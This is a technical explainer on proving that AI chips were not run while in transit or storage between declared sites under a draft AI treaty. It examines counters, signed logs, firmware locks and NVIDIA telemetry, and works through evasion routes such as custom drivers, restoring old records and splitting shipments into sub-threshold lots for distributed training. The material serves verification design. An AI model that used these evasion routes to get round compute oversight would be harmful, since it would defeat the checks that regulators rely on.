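# Proving That an AI Chip Was Not Run Between Leaving One Site and Arriving at Another

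## What has to be proved and what a chip can say about it

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip often used as the reference point, can perform about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of AI computation) per second at 16-bit precision. Developers of the largest models need thousands of such chips, and few companies can make them. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore have each party declare where its chips are and have inspectors check what the chips are doing there. Moving the chips interrupts this monitoring. They may spend days on a truck or months in a warehouse, away from the cameras and power meters at either end, and they can still run if somebody supplies electricity, cooling and a host machine.

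The parties may want proof that nobody secretly used the chips for computing between the two sites. The holder is the party that physically possesses the chips and might want to run them, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing that they did not run. The transfer interval is the time between the last trusted reading at departure and the first trusted reading at arrival, including any storage.

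### The rules a transfer would fall under

One concrete setting is the treaty drafted in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under this proposal, which is not in force, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find, list and consolidate its chips and to hand over a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

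The drafters expect data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stay where they are if their operators can secure them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to a manageable number of sites, some of which might need new buildings first. Many small lots of chips could therefore be in transit or storage at once during the opening months, when a shortage of inspectors would be a particular problem.

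After that, a party would give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move, and the technical body could demand chain-of-custody records, a written trail of who had the chips and when. Emergency transfers could go ahead with notice "as soon as practicable", and the technical body would check afterwards that the move happened as reported. Evidence inside the chip would matter most in these emergency transfers, since perhaps no outsider saw the journey. Two other rules widen the set of chips in question. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body certified their destruction, and inspectors would track newly made chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility.

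Article VII of the draft covers chips whose use nobody can verify well enough. Their owner must power them off, and inspectors or some other approved mechanism must verify "continually" that they stay off. The article is aimed at declared facilities, but its description also fits a chip in a crate. The check is fairly simple in a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes unplugging particular chips or servers and confirming it with cameras, physical inspection or, in some cases, the site's power draw. The building's cameras and power readings can't follow the chips onto a truck. An inspector could ride along and then sit beside the pallet for three months, which may be the right answer for a small, valuable shipment. For hundreds of shipments, the verifier will want something the chips carry themselves.

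### The claim

The verifier needs a statement that the chip performed no more than B floating-point operations during the transfer interval, where B is a number the parties fix in advance.

B should not be zero, because reading a chip usually means starting it, a technician may have to test it after a rough journey, and no counter registers work smaller than its smallest step. If a counter ticks once an hour, an unchanged reading is compatible with almost an hour of work, which for an H100 at full speed is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Across 1,000 chips, the unrecorded work could total 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a third of the amount at which the draft treaty begins to require monitoring of a training run. The parties therefore need a limit for the whole shipment as well as for each chip.

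A chip can do no more computation than its peak rate multiplied by the length of the interval, so the verifier always has an upper bound, even without evidence. The evidence has to lower that bound to B.

The claim also leaves out chips that were never on the register, and even a perfect reading from every chip in a shipment would tell the verifier nothing about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for what known data centres do from showing that no party has hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips. Chips in transit fit neither task neatly, because the verifier knows they exist but no known data centre contains them.

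### Why a silent record is weak evidence by itself

Proving that something did not happen means ruling out every way it could have, whereas one good example is enough to prove that it did. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They say inspectors cope with it by basing their checks on declared objects, searching separately for omissions and inconsistencies, and relying on the limited supply of computing power, since every hour accounted for reduces what could be hidden.

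The approach suits chips in transit quite well because there is a fixed number of them, each with an identity and a known top speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same limits for what it calls compute accounting. The operator shows receipts for all the work its chips did, and if the receipts add up to the chips' total capacity, none was left for a secret project. In the paper's design, a separate security processor, sealed in with the AI chip, could also certify time the chip spent idle or offline.

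For a chip in a crate, though, nearly all of the capacity is idle time, so the whole case depends on the idle-time entry. A chip without power cannot record that it stayed off. The verifier has only a reading from before the trip and one from after, and infers from their agreement that nothing happened in between.

That inference holds only under three conditions. First, every way of running the chip must leave a mark. If software on the host computer keeps the count, the holder can run the chip from a different host without increasing the count. Second, the holder must not be able to remove the mark by erasing it or by restoring a copy of the memory made before the run. Third, the record must belong to this chip. Otherwise, a holder with two chips could run one, leave the other in its box, and present the unused chip's record for both.

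Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the holder ran the chips. Let p be the probability that a secret run would leave the record unchanged. If any one of the conditions above fails, p moves towards 1. Assume also that an honest holder's record never changes. After the verifier sees an unchanged record, the probability of a secret run is 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9). If p is 0.01, this probability falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. If p is 0.5, it falls only to about 5 percent. If the holder can always remove the traces of a run, p is 1 and the verifier learns nothing from an unchanged record.

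### A count, a log and a lock

A count of use is a stored number that rises when the chip is powered, started or computing. The verifier reads it at departure and again at arrival and subtracts. Counts are compact and easy to compare, but they don't show what the chip did. A count of starts is also a poor measure of computation, since the chip may run for a minute or a month after each start.

A signed log of starts holds more information. Each time the chip starts, it adds an entry, perhaps with the version of the software it loaded, and signs the entry with a secret key. The verifier can then match the entries against the holder's account, such as one start for a customs inspection and one for a test on arrival. Dating the entries requires a separate trusted clock, because the chip can't keep time without power. Without such a clock, the log gives only the order of the starts.

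A lock prevents the chip from computing without an operating licence, which is a signed permission limited in time or in amount of use. Nobody issues a licence for the journey, so the question becomes whether the chip could have run, not whether it did. Petrie and colleagues write that rules built into hardware prevent violations directly, while verification depends on finding violators afterwards and on a punishment that deters. They add that hardware rules are harder to build and give great power to whoever sets them.

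In a transfer, a verifier can read a count or a log only if the chip arrives. The lock is the only one of the three that still helps if the holder keeps the shipment, so it needs stronger protection. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to verify past use, but a guarantee about future use requires one that disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

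All three are still some way from finished products. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, but rates signed reports that build on existing commercial security features as near-term.

### The security tools, in plain words

Every design for producing evidence that a chip was not run in transit uses the same few ideas from computer security. Suppose a chip leaves a site with its start counter at 412.

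Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It might set the clock speed and switch on the memory before any ordinary program loads. If firmware does the counting, whoever controls the firmware can change the count.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but even a small change, such as from "start 412" to "start 413", gives an unrelated one. Nobody has a practical way to make different data that matches a given fingerprint. If each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it, deleting an entry from the middle leaves a hash that doesn't match the entry now before it. Removing the latest entries leaves no mismatch, so the log also needs a counter.

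A digital signature shows which private key was used to sign a message. The chip holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check its signatures. If the chip signs "count 412" and the chip's holder changes the text to "count 411", the check fails. The signature doesn't prove that 412 was the true count, because a chip with a doctored counter will still produce a valid signature on a false number.

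With secure boot, a chip checks that an approved key, usually the manufacturer's, has signed its firmware before running it. As long as this check works, the holder cannot load new firmware that skips the counting step. The holder might instead try an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence, rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory. If the stored value is 7, version 6 will not load.

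The root of trust is the part of the chip that the other checks depend on and that nothing else on the chip checks. Ansari reports that on the H100 it rests on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. If the key used to approve firmware were stored in ordinary memory, the chip's holder could replace it with their own key and approve any firmware.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends with a question and that the chip must include in its signed answer. If someone replays a recording of the chip's answer from departure, it fails at arrival because it contains a different nonce from the one the inspector just sent. The nonce shows that the chip signed the answer after receiving the question, but not that the stored count is the latest one, because the holder might have restored an old count the day before the inspection.

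An attestation combines these pieces in a statement about a device's state, which the device signs with a key held inside it. For example, the statement might give the chip's identity, its firmware hash, a start count of 412 and the nonce 58213. The verifier compares the identity with the register, the hash with that of the approved firmware, and the count with the reading at departure.

A monotonic counter is designed to increase and never decrease. If a counter of chip starts reads 412 at departure and 415 at arrival, the chip started three times in between, and the holder has to explain why.

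One-time-programmable memory is one way to build such a counter. It consists of fuses or antifuses, which the chip can change once and nobody is supposed to be able to change back. With eight of them, three starts might be recorded as 00000111, and a fourth would change that to 00001111. Ordinary binary counting would not work, because going from three (011) to four (100) means clearing two bits. Using one fuse per start fills the memory quickly, so designers have to choose which events to record.

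### Who might be holding the chips

The probability that a secret run leaves no trace depends heavily on who holds the chip. A careless firm, a smuggler and a state laboratory are useful reference points.

The careless firm does not plan to deceive anyone. An engineer powers up a rack in the warehouse to see whether it survived the trip, or a manager lends expensive idle hardware to a colleague for two weeks. Any marks the chip makes by default will still be there on arrival. Other firms may cheat deliberately. Petrie and Aarne treat a regulated company as a covert adversary, which cheats if it expects to escape detection, and they think fear of whistleblowers would keep the number of people involved small. Their counterexample is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. Ansari expects companies that cheat to rely mostly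 on firmware and software, with little physical tampering.

A smuggler has money, skill and physical possession of the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes as its main threat a clandestine, billion-dollar project by a non-state group to unlock chips at scale, and treats 10,000 chips or more as the number worth defending. Ansari judges that well-resourced non-state groups could realistically carry out physical attacks, but only selectively. If the smuggler never intends to deliver the chips, the lock is the evidence that matters.

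The state laboratory has equipment for taking chips apart, probing them and editing their circuits. Ansari argues that this work does not scale, because treating thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about a weakness planted during design or manufacture. But Petrie and Aarne argue that a state that openly broke its commitments could assign thousands of experts to the problem and make a successful attack routine. Ansari's argument looks stronger for a transfer that ends in an inspection, because a covert holder must repair the record of every chip it used, by a fixed date and without visible damage. A flaw common to the whole production run would remove most of that difficulty.

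The think tank CNAS (2024) sorts the problem by conduct instead of means, into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An adversary's means do not determine its conduct, since a state may act covertly and a small smuggling ring may openly keep the goods. The standard of proof has to fit both. Ansari suggests a standard of tamper evidence, under which breaking the mechanism should cost firms and smugglers more than complying, and a state that breaks it should leave traces for inspectors to find.

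*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current trusted execution environments, the isolated areas in which processors handle sensitive work, depend on the manufacturer being honest and on nobody with physical access attacking them. Verification under an agreement cannot assume the second condition, because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, the users themselves could be the attackers. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip verification to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to hold against a competent state that fears being caught would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Until the technology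 matures, they would rely on continuous on-site monitoring or on keeping the chips switched off, but for chips in a crate in a warehouse, being switched off is what has to be proved.

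## How much computation undetected running could yield

A thousand H100s can reach the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring a training run in under three hours and pass its threshold for banning one in under twelve days. Calculations like these determine the limit B for a shipment and how good a counter the parties need.

### The formula and the thresholds

The sum multiplies four numbers:

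computation = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip runs below its peak rate on real jobs because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The fraction of the peak that it achieves is called its utilisation. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic as 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the peak is half that. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Without sparsity, this gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100.

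A holder who trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would get about 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second from each H100, which would make every H100 total about 2.5 times lower. The verifier should still plan on the higher rate, because the holder chooses the number format. Under the draft, the count is the higher of the operations performed and their 16-bit equivalent, so an 8-bit operation counts in full.

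The draft agreement allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without notice or approval. Parties must report larger runs in advance and get written approval from inspectors. They may not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

These amounts can be compared with the computation needed to train a model, which is six operations times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used for each token, times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public project whose model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,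 so a large open project in late 2026 is already well over the ban's limit.

### What different shipments could do

Sixteen H100s reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 H100s partly because a small unregistered group of chips could reach the monitoring level, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. A shipment of 1,000 H100s could exceed the banned level in 14 days, performing about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 16-bit rate, it would perform 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time and need 29 days to reach 10²⁴.

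A shipment of newer chips can be smaller and still yield enough computation to matter. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips, each with a peak of 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, nearly nine times the H100's. The times below assume 50 percent utilisation for these chips too, a guess carried over from the H100.

| Hardware | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Total in 14 days |
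|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H100s | 14.5 days | 145 days | 4 years | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| 16 H100s | 7.2 days | 72 days | 2 years | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| One server with 8 Rubin chips | 40 hours | 16.5 days | 165 days | 8.5 × 10²² |
| One rack with 72 Rubin chips | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 18.4 days | 7.6 × 10²³ |

One rack is therefore equivalent to about 630 H100s. Numerical precision affects the rack's speed more than an H100's, because the rack's 16-bit peak is less than a quarter of its 8-bit peak. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, the rack would need about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Its 4-bit training mode has twice the 8-bit peak and could cut this to about nine days at the same utilisation.

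A shipping document that gives only the number of chips can mislead readers about their total computing capacity. By the draft's measure, at 8-bit precision, two Rubin chips have more capacity than 16 H100s.

### How finely a counter must measure

Suppose the parties agree that a whole shipment may hide at most 10²² FLOP. Dividing by the number of chips and by the rate gives the time each chip may run without anybody knowing:

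| H100s in the shipment | Hidden running allowed per chip |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds |

The total is always 10⁷ chip-seconds, or about 116 days on one chip. For Rubin chips, the three allowances fall to about 19 minutes, 2 minutes, and 11 seconds.

A counter that ticks once an hour is good enough for a shipment of 1,000 H100s but not for one of 10,000, which could perform 3.6 × 10²² FLOP undetected between ticks. Even for the smaller shipment, it is good enough only if it saves the partial hour when the power goes off. If the partial hour resets to zero, a holder can run every chip for 59 minutes, restart it, and repeat this for weeks without adding a tick.

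For the largest shipments, a counter of powered-on time would use up a 100-second allowance during the arrival check alone, because a server usually takes some minutes to start. The verifier would need to either use a counter that registers arithmetic or subtract the start-up time of every session that both sides agree took place.

If the parties cared only about the ban on new training runs, they could set B at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²². Each of 1,000 H100s could then run undetected for more than eleven days, and a crude counter would be enough. But a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later on other chips, so a hundred shipments that each hide 10²² FLOP can contribute 10²⁴ FLOP to one model. The stricter limit provides some margin against this, though a yearly cap on each holder's unexplained computation would address it more directly.

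### Power, cooling and set-up

The arithmetic so far assumes that the holder can power the chips. A thousand H100s fill 125 eight-chip servers. According to NVIDIA, each server draws up to 10.2 kW, so together they need up to about 1.3 MW, not counting any separate cooling plant. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* reports that the eight-chip board alone typically draws 5.6 kW, so even a minimal improvised setup would need about 0.7 MW per thousand chips.

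Each server also weighs 130 kg, runs on 200 to 240 volts and needs at least three of its six power supplies working to start. Its fans move about half a cubic metre of air per second, which must enter at 30 °C or cooler. The whole set weighs about 16 tonnes and needs about 65 cubic metres of air per second. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* gives four servers per rack as typical, so the set would fill 32 racks of roughly 40 kW each.

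Each Rubin chip draws more power than an H100. NVIDIA's figures for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips imply 2.5 MW per thousand. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's guide, puts an eight-chip server at about 24 kW, or 3 MW per thousand chips, and lists liquid cooling as a requirement, so ventilation alone would not be enough. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, however, H100 servers at full power would use about 350 MWh, and Rubin servers roughly a quarter of that.

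Given these numbers, a moving truck is a poor place for a large secret run. A trailer might carry the 125 servers, but not a megawatt generator, its fuel and the cooling as well. Generating 350 MWh would take roughly 90,000 litres of diesel, about three road tankers' worth. Most journeys also end within days. Running a single server is more practical, since a modest generator can supply 10 kW. In 14 days, an eight-chip H100 server would perform just under 10²² FLOP. An eight-chip Rubin server would come close to the post-training limit in that time, if the holder also brought its liquid cooling.

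A warehouse removes most of these obstacles. It can have a permanent electricity supply and room for cooling equipment, and chips may stay there for months. Outsiders might not notice the chips running. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100.

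Setting up the chips also takes time. NVIDIA (2023) advertises that its packaged H100 cluster "deploys in weeks". If assembling and repacking 1,000 chips took ten days out of a 14-day interval, the remaining four days would yield about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for the ban on new training runs but above the one for the ban on post-training. If the chips were in storage for 90 days, losing the same ten days would hardly matter, and the total could reach 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A holder could also shorten the setup by having racks, cables and cooling ready in advance, and would save more time if the chips travelled inside their servers.

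Choosing a warehouse with a weak electricity supply would limit how much computation the chips could do undetected. Over 90 days, H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on an average of about 160 kW, and Rubin chips on about 40 kW. Keeping H100s below 10²² FLOP would require a supply averaging no more than 1.6 kW, which is less than many electric kettles draw. A meter on the building can therefore help to rule out a large training run, but it can't enforce the 10²² FLOP limit in any warehouse with ordinary lighting and heating. To enforce that limit, the verifier needs evidence from the chips, or seals and people watching them.

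### Training across small sites

Networking used to be another obstacle. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange data at every step, over connections hundreds or thousands of times faster than home internet. A holder with servers in a warehouse would have had to build that network too.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) largely removes this reassurance by showing that a large model can be trained over ordinary internet links. The model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a generation newer than the H100. In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for 20 minutes, compressed the changes more than 146-fold and shared them, and then all continued from the average. With download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload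 speeds of at most 110, the exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. The run used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the banned amount, and the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster.

Individual servers could work in the same way with cheap office networking, even if they were in different warehouses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, connects them at 100 megabits per second and trains for up to about two years. The developer needed two sites and about $1.6 million of hardware to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, and 34 sites and $31 million to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

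Spreading the work across more sites makes training less efficient, mainly because copies that train on different data diverge, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. In the simulation, efficiency fell from 80 percent with two sites to 37 percent with 34 and 26 percent with 101. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so the figures for the largest networks are extrapolations, though the result for two sites depends little on extrapolation.

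The holder of a shipment of 1,000 H100s could divide it into 63 lots of 16 or fewer, each lot drawing about 20 kW, and bring them back together before the inspection on arrival. In 14 days the lots would still perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If their efficiency lay between Rahman's values for 34 and 101 sites, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 3 to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Ansari compares this splitting to money launderers breaking up payments to stay below reporting limits. Because the lots could still train a model together, B has to cover all of them combined.

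The chips need not stay for the whole run either. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days with 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. This shows that a training run can continue while machines come and go, as chips from successive shipments would. However, the run totaled only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, so it is weak evidence about much larger runs. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller run, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate machines with one card each.

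Watching internet traffic is unlikely to expose such a network. Rahman estimates that each site could run on less than 40 megabits per second, well within the capacity of an ordinary household connection, and could disguise its traffic pattern. Registers of chips, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections look more promising, partly because every extra site needs people to install and maintain the machines.

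The registration rule in MIRI's draft now also covers any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, according to the institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The rule previously missed a group of 50 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, because its speed falls just under 16 H100-equivalents. Such a group has 4,000 GB of memory, about three times as much as 16 H100s, so it can hold a much larger model. Moving it would now fall under the transfer rules. MIRI says the change nearly doubles an evader's costs, while Rahman's paper, a month later, gives an increase of about 50 percent for a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both expect the evader to need about five times as many sites.

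### Uses that need less computation

Chips in a shipment can still do useful work with less than 10²² FLOP. After the main run, Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chat assistant by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, this took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or under two hours on 1,000 H100s. The assistant beat the two chat models of similar size in the comparison on an instruction-following test and one of two mathematics tests, but one of those models did clearly better on the other mathematics test. Post-training is also easier to spread over small sites than the original training, according to Rahman. If the parties worry about a holder adapting an existing model for a forbidden purpose, a B of 10²² is too high, and they may have to ask for evidence that the chips ran nothing beyond agreed tests.

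Inference, which means running a finished model, is even harder to limit by counting operations. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so 10²² FLOP is enough for more than 200 billion tokens from a model with 23 billion active parameters. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training, so a limit on running time would allow fewer tokens, but still a great many. Small-scale inference hardly needs registered chips. NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktop machines. A large shipment would allow inference at much greater volume, such as thousands of AI agents working on a research problem at once. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That is less reassuring now,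 because models have improved a good deal since then.

Copying stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, requires almost no AI computation. The data drives in NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server are separate from the AI chips and hold about 30 TB. A model with 535 billion parameters takes up 535 GB at one byte per parameter, so one server could carry dozens of copies. Someone could remove a drive and read it in another computer without changing any counter on the AI chips. The parties can prevent this only before departure, by removing or erasing the drives while an inspector watches.

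## Reading the counters that chips already keep

AI chips already keep running totals that help their owners find faults and manage electricity use. If a total survives a journey with the power off, a verifier could use it without any change to the hardware. NVIDIA's chips keep at least two such totals, one of running time and one of memory errors. Some of Intel's server processors were also able to sign a record of how long they had been powered on.

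### NVIDIA's run-time counter

Operators read an NVIDIA chip's internal figures through the NVIDIA Management Library or nvidia-smi, a command-line tool based on it. Both work through the driver, the software that lets a host computer control the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, version 595 of the library added a query for the chip's total running time. NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines this as the cumulative number of seconds "the GPU has had the driver loaded". The query returns a number with no signature.

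NVIDIA's *Device Queries* lists the query as available for "all products with an inforom". The infoROM stores a small amount of configuration and state data in flash memory on the chip's board, and keeps it without power. It also holds the board's part number on all NVIDIA products, so every current data-centre chip, including the H100, probably has the counter. Older drivers don't offer the query, so an inspector may have to bring a newer driver.

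The infoROM stores the running time in a "black box" record, which the system updates in separate saves. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time* describes a query for the time of the latest save in the current session but gives no interval between saves. If the seconds since the last save are lost when the power fails, short runs might add nothing to the total. An honest holder could also appear to have restored an old record. For example, if an inspector reads 5,000,000 seconds at departure and somebody cuts the power before the next save, the chip might report 4,999,400 on arrival. The inspector can guard against this by shutting the chip down properly, restarting it and using the second reading. A laboratory could measure the save interval by running a chip for a known time, cutting the power and reading the total again.

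The driver can stay loaded for much longer than the chip spends computing. According to NVIDIA, the driver on Linux unloads when no program is using the chip, unless the operator has switched on persistence mode, which keeps it loaded. A chip that sits idle for a day in persistence mode adds 86,400 seconds to its counter. This error doesn't hide computing from the verifier, because under the standard driver a chip can't compute for longer than the counter shows. If the total rises by 1,800 seconds on each of 1,000 H100s, the whole shipment could have performed about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP at the planning rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, well below the draft treaty's monitoring level.

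That bound fails if the holder can run the chip without the standard driver. By NVIDIA's definition, a chip that has power but no driver adds nothing to the total, and a holder with its own driver might be able to compute in that state. Whether this would work depends on which component does the counting, which NVIDIA's entry for the counter doesn't specify. If the driver counts, a modified driver can leave the counting out, but if firmware on the chip counts, the holder would probably also have to defeat secure boot. Until somebody tests this on real chips, the verifier should assume that the total covers only sessions with NVIDIA's unmodified driver.

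Resetting the total looks harder than avoiding it, at least for an ordinary administrator. The nvidia-smi tool has options for clearing some error counts and the list of past programs, but none for clearing the running time. NVIDIA's library can also check the infoROM against its checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data to reveal accidental damage. But an ordinary checksum needs no secret key, so anyone able to rewrite the flash memory could compute a matching one. Whoever controls the host could also falsify the reading before the inspector sees it. The inspector should therefore read the chips from a host, or at least a start-up drive, that the verifier supplies.

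### Energy totals and power readings

NVIDIA's data-centre chips keep a running total, in thousandths of a joule, of the energy they have used since the driver last reloaded. The total restarts from zero after a chip has travelled in a crate, so it is no evidence about the journey. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre cards have this counter and that workstation and consumer cards generally lack it. For one type of server card, nvidia-smi's list of fields wrongly showed the counter as missing, and only a direct query to the library revealed it.

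The energy total could still help with chips that stay switched on in storage, if the driver remains loaded and the holder claims they sat idle. Its reliability depends on the sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA cards, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They ran a program that alternated between heavy work and rest at a fixed rate, then used the reported power to work out which moments the sensor had averaged. The A100's reading changed about every 100 milliseconds but covered only 25 milliseconds of that time, so it missed 75 percent of the running time. The H100's instant reading had the same 25-millisecond window, while its default reading was an average over one second.

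The gaps matter most when the work repeats at about the same rate as the sensor's measurements. For an A100 workload that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Adding short pauses to shift the work relative to the sensor's measurements reduced this to below 5 percent. On the cards that Yang and colleagues could check against an external meter, steady readings were mostly within 5 percent of the true value, and each card's error was a nearly constant proportion of that value.

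It is less clear whether the energy total has the same gaps. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) applies the 25 percent finding to the total and treats naive use of it as unreliable, whereas *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats the total as exact for its purpose because the hardware adds it up. Yang and colleagues worked from power readings, so their tests do not show whether the energy total has these gaps.

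The disagreement over sensor error hardly matters for detecting a long secret run. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* gives an idle draw of about 77 W for an A100, and an H100 can draw 700 W. If an H100 idles at about the same level as an A100, it would use 93 megajoules over 14 idle days and about 850 over 14 days at full power. A sensor error of 30 percent could not hide that difference. But if a shipment of 1,000 H100s split a computation of 10²² FLOP, each chip would run for only 2.8 hours. That would add about 6 megajoules, or 7 percent, to its 14-day idle total. This is close to the sensor's ordinary error, so the verifier would need to calibrate each chip's sensor beforehand.

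### Memory errors and other records

Bits in an AI chip's memory occasionally flip, and the chip detects most of these errors and corrects many of them. NVIDIA provides a count of errors since the driver last loaded and a lifetime count, which relies on the infoROM. Administrators can clear the lifetime count on older chips, but NVIDIA does not support clearing it on the A100 generation or later.

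An unchanged error total is weak evidence that one chip was not run, because a healthy chip may run for weeks without an error. Unchanged totals across a whole shipment could be stronger evidence. If each chip averaged one error per 1,000 hours of running, a rate chosen only for illustration, a single chip could run for 14 days and still have a 71 percent chance of showing no new error. At the same rate, 1,000 chips that each ran for 2.8 hours would average about 2.8 errors between them, with about a 6 percent chance of none at all. Real errors tend to cluster on a few bad chips, which makes the test weaker than this, and the verifier would need measured error rates for the chip model in question. Still, a new error on a chip that supposedly never left its crate would need explaining. On chips that retire faulty areas of memory, NVIDIA's library can list the retired areas with timestamps,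 though these may be wrong if the clock that supplied them was wrong.

Most of the remaining figures, including the event log, cover only the time since the last driver load or reset. Process accounting records the resources each program used. These records would be valuable evidence, but an administrator can switch off the accounting or clear the records, and new entries overwrite the oldest.

Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that logs power-ups, temperatures and faults. Its log can show that a server ran when the holder claims it never did. However, an administrator can usually clear the log, and it doesn't cover chips that the holder moved to another server. Some NVIDIA chips report the serial number of the chassis they are in, so an inspector can at least match chips to servers at both sites.

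Most of the evidence on AMD's chips concerns energy. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares power derived from the energy counters of the MI250X and MI300, AMD's accelerators for supercomputers, with readings from other sensors on the chip and in the server. Its purpose is to attribute energy to running programs. A verifier would also need to know whether the counters' totals survive a power cut. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that few studies have examined even the accuracy of AMD's built-in sensor. NVIDIA's tools don't read Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips, so for a mixed shipment the parties would need each manufacturer to declare which totals its chips keep, where they are stored and who can change them.

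### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service

NVIDIA also offers an optional service that collects such figures continuously and shows data-centre operators their chips' usage, settings and errors on a dashboard. A program that the customer installs on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud but can't change the chips' settings. By May 2026 the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, was free to owners of Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA also checks the chips' integrity cryptographically, using its remote attestation service.

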